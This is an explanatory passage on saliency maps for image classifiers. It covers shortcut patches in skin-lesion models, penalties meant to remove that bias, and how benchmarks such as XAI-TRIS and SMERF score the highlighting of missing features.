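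This also suggests mapping the difference between the two scores when a network has two classes. On a benign picture, this map would give the patch its full weight, so the usual map did not show this influence partly because it explained only one score. On a malignant picture without a patch, the difference map would still have nothing to highlight.

The second penalty changed how the network behaved, which is good evidence that the "malignant" maps captured a real influence. But the patch still had a large effect. As the last column shows, the network recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43 per cent with one. This contradicts Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that their strategy successfully removes the bias, although the network's accuracy of 0.81 on pictures without patches equalled that of a network trained without the bias.

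The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty by testing on unbiased pictures, which a developer might not have. When they repeated the experiment with a weaker bias, the second penalty raised accuracy on the reversed patches from 0.46 to 0.64. With a vision transformer, accuracy rose only from 0.56 to 0.60.

### Does an absence have a place?

A saliency map can highlight a missing feature only if the feature has an expected location. If the timestamp always appears in the top-left corner, the map can highlight that corner when the stamp is missing, because adding one there would change the answer. If the feature could appear anywhere, as the green pixel could, no single region accounts for the answer "no".

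We can calculate how the evidence spreads. Half of the images have a green pixel, and suppose it is equally likely to be in any position. Someone who has inspected a fraction $h$ of the pixels and found no green should believe that there is none with probability

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1 - h)} = \frac{1}{2 - h}$$

Suppose that half of all images contain a single green pixel at a random position, and that an image is checked pixel by pixel without finding it. The probability that the image has no green pixel is 50 per cent at the start, 67 per cent after half of the image, and 100 per cent only at the end. Leaving out one of the 1,024 pixels lowers it by just 0.1 percentage points, whereas finding a green pixel proves at once that one is present. A faithful map of the green pixel's presence is therefore one bright dot. If the pixel is absent, a faithful map might be an even grey, which looks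 the same as a map that contains no information.

A planted-feature test can't distinguish those two maps either, because the target region would be the whole image and every map would pass.

Zhou and colleagues' watermark is an intermediate case, because it could appear anywhere inside a rectangle that covered 31 per cent of the image on average. When the watermark was missing, a map that spread its weight evenly over the rectangle would get a perfect share. But if the watermark covers only 1.4 per cent of the image, each pixel in the rectangle would be about 22 times dimmer than if the same weight fell only on a visible watermark, so a person could easily overlook the highlighting.

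Researchers have dealt with this problem in different ways when defining the right answer:

| Test | Where the feature can be | What counts as right when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs, watermark | Anywhere in a rectangle | The whole rectangle |
| *XAI-TRIS*, fixed pieces | One place for the T, another for the L | Both places |
| *XAI-TRIS*, moved and rotated pieces | Anywhere | Only the piece that is there |
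| SMERF | Anywhere | Only visible objects, or nothing |

For the fixed pieces, Clark and colleagues count the empty place as correct, but whether a method can highlight it depends partly on the background. For logistic regression, Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero multiplies each pixel by its weight, so it would give the empty place a score of exactly 0 on a black background. White noise is rarely exactly zero, so the T's place gets some score even when the T is missing. The published settings imply that the T stands out from the noise by only about an eighth of the noise's standard deviation, which makes the average absolute score in its place only about 1 per cent higher when the T is there.

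For the moved and rotated pieces, counting only the visible piece could penalise a correct map. A network could detect Ts anywhere in the image and output "L" whenever it found none. It would be right every time without recognising the L, and a faithful map would spread its weight over the places where a T might have been. Clark and colleagues accept that a network may use only some of the pixels they count as right, and two of their three measures allow for this. That doesn't help here, because this network's evidence would lie mostly outside the marked region.

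SMERF avoids the problem by leaving out the 21 of 72 combinations of rule and image group in which the label follows from missing boxes alone, because they have no relevant object to score. When the label depends on both a present box and a missing one, Kim and colleagues score only the present one. For example, when the large box makes the absence of a small box decisive, the correct map marks only the large box.

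Leaving out absences keeps the scoring simple, but a method can then do well on SMERF without explaining many of the "no" answers. Counting absences, however, can mislead the reader. If a map highlights an empty corner of an X-ray, a radiologist learns which region the network used but not which feature was missing there, and may take the bright spot as a sign of disease. A non-target map does show the missing feature, but on another patient's X-ray.

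Hesse and colleagues checked their results by adding the missing feature to an image and mapping the same class again. In the green-pixel images, the negative weight rose from 0 to 10.4. In the skin-lesion images, where the missing feature was a patch, it rose from 927 to 1,469, which means much of the weight was there before they added the patch. The patch's effect was clearer in the network's "malignant" score, which fell from −0.06 to −0.73.
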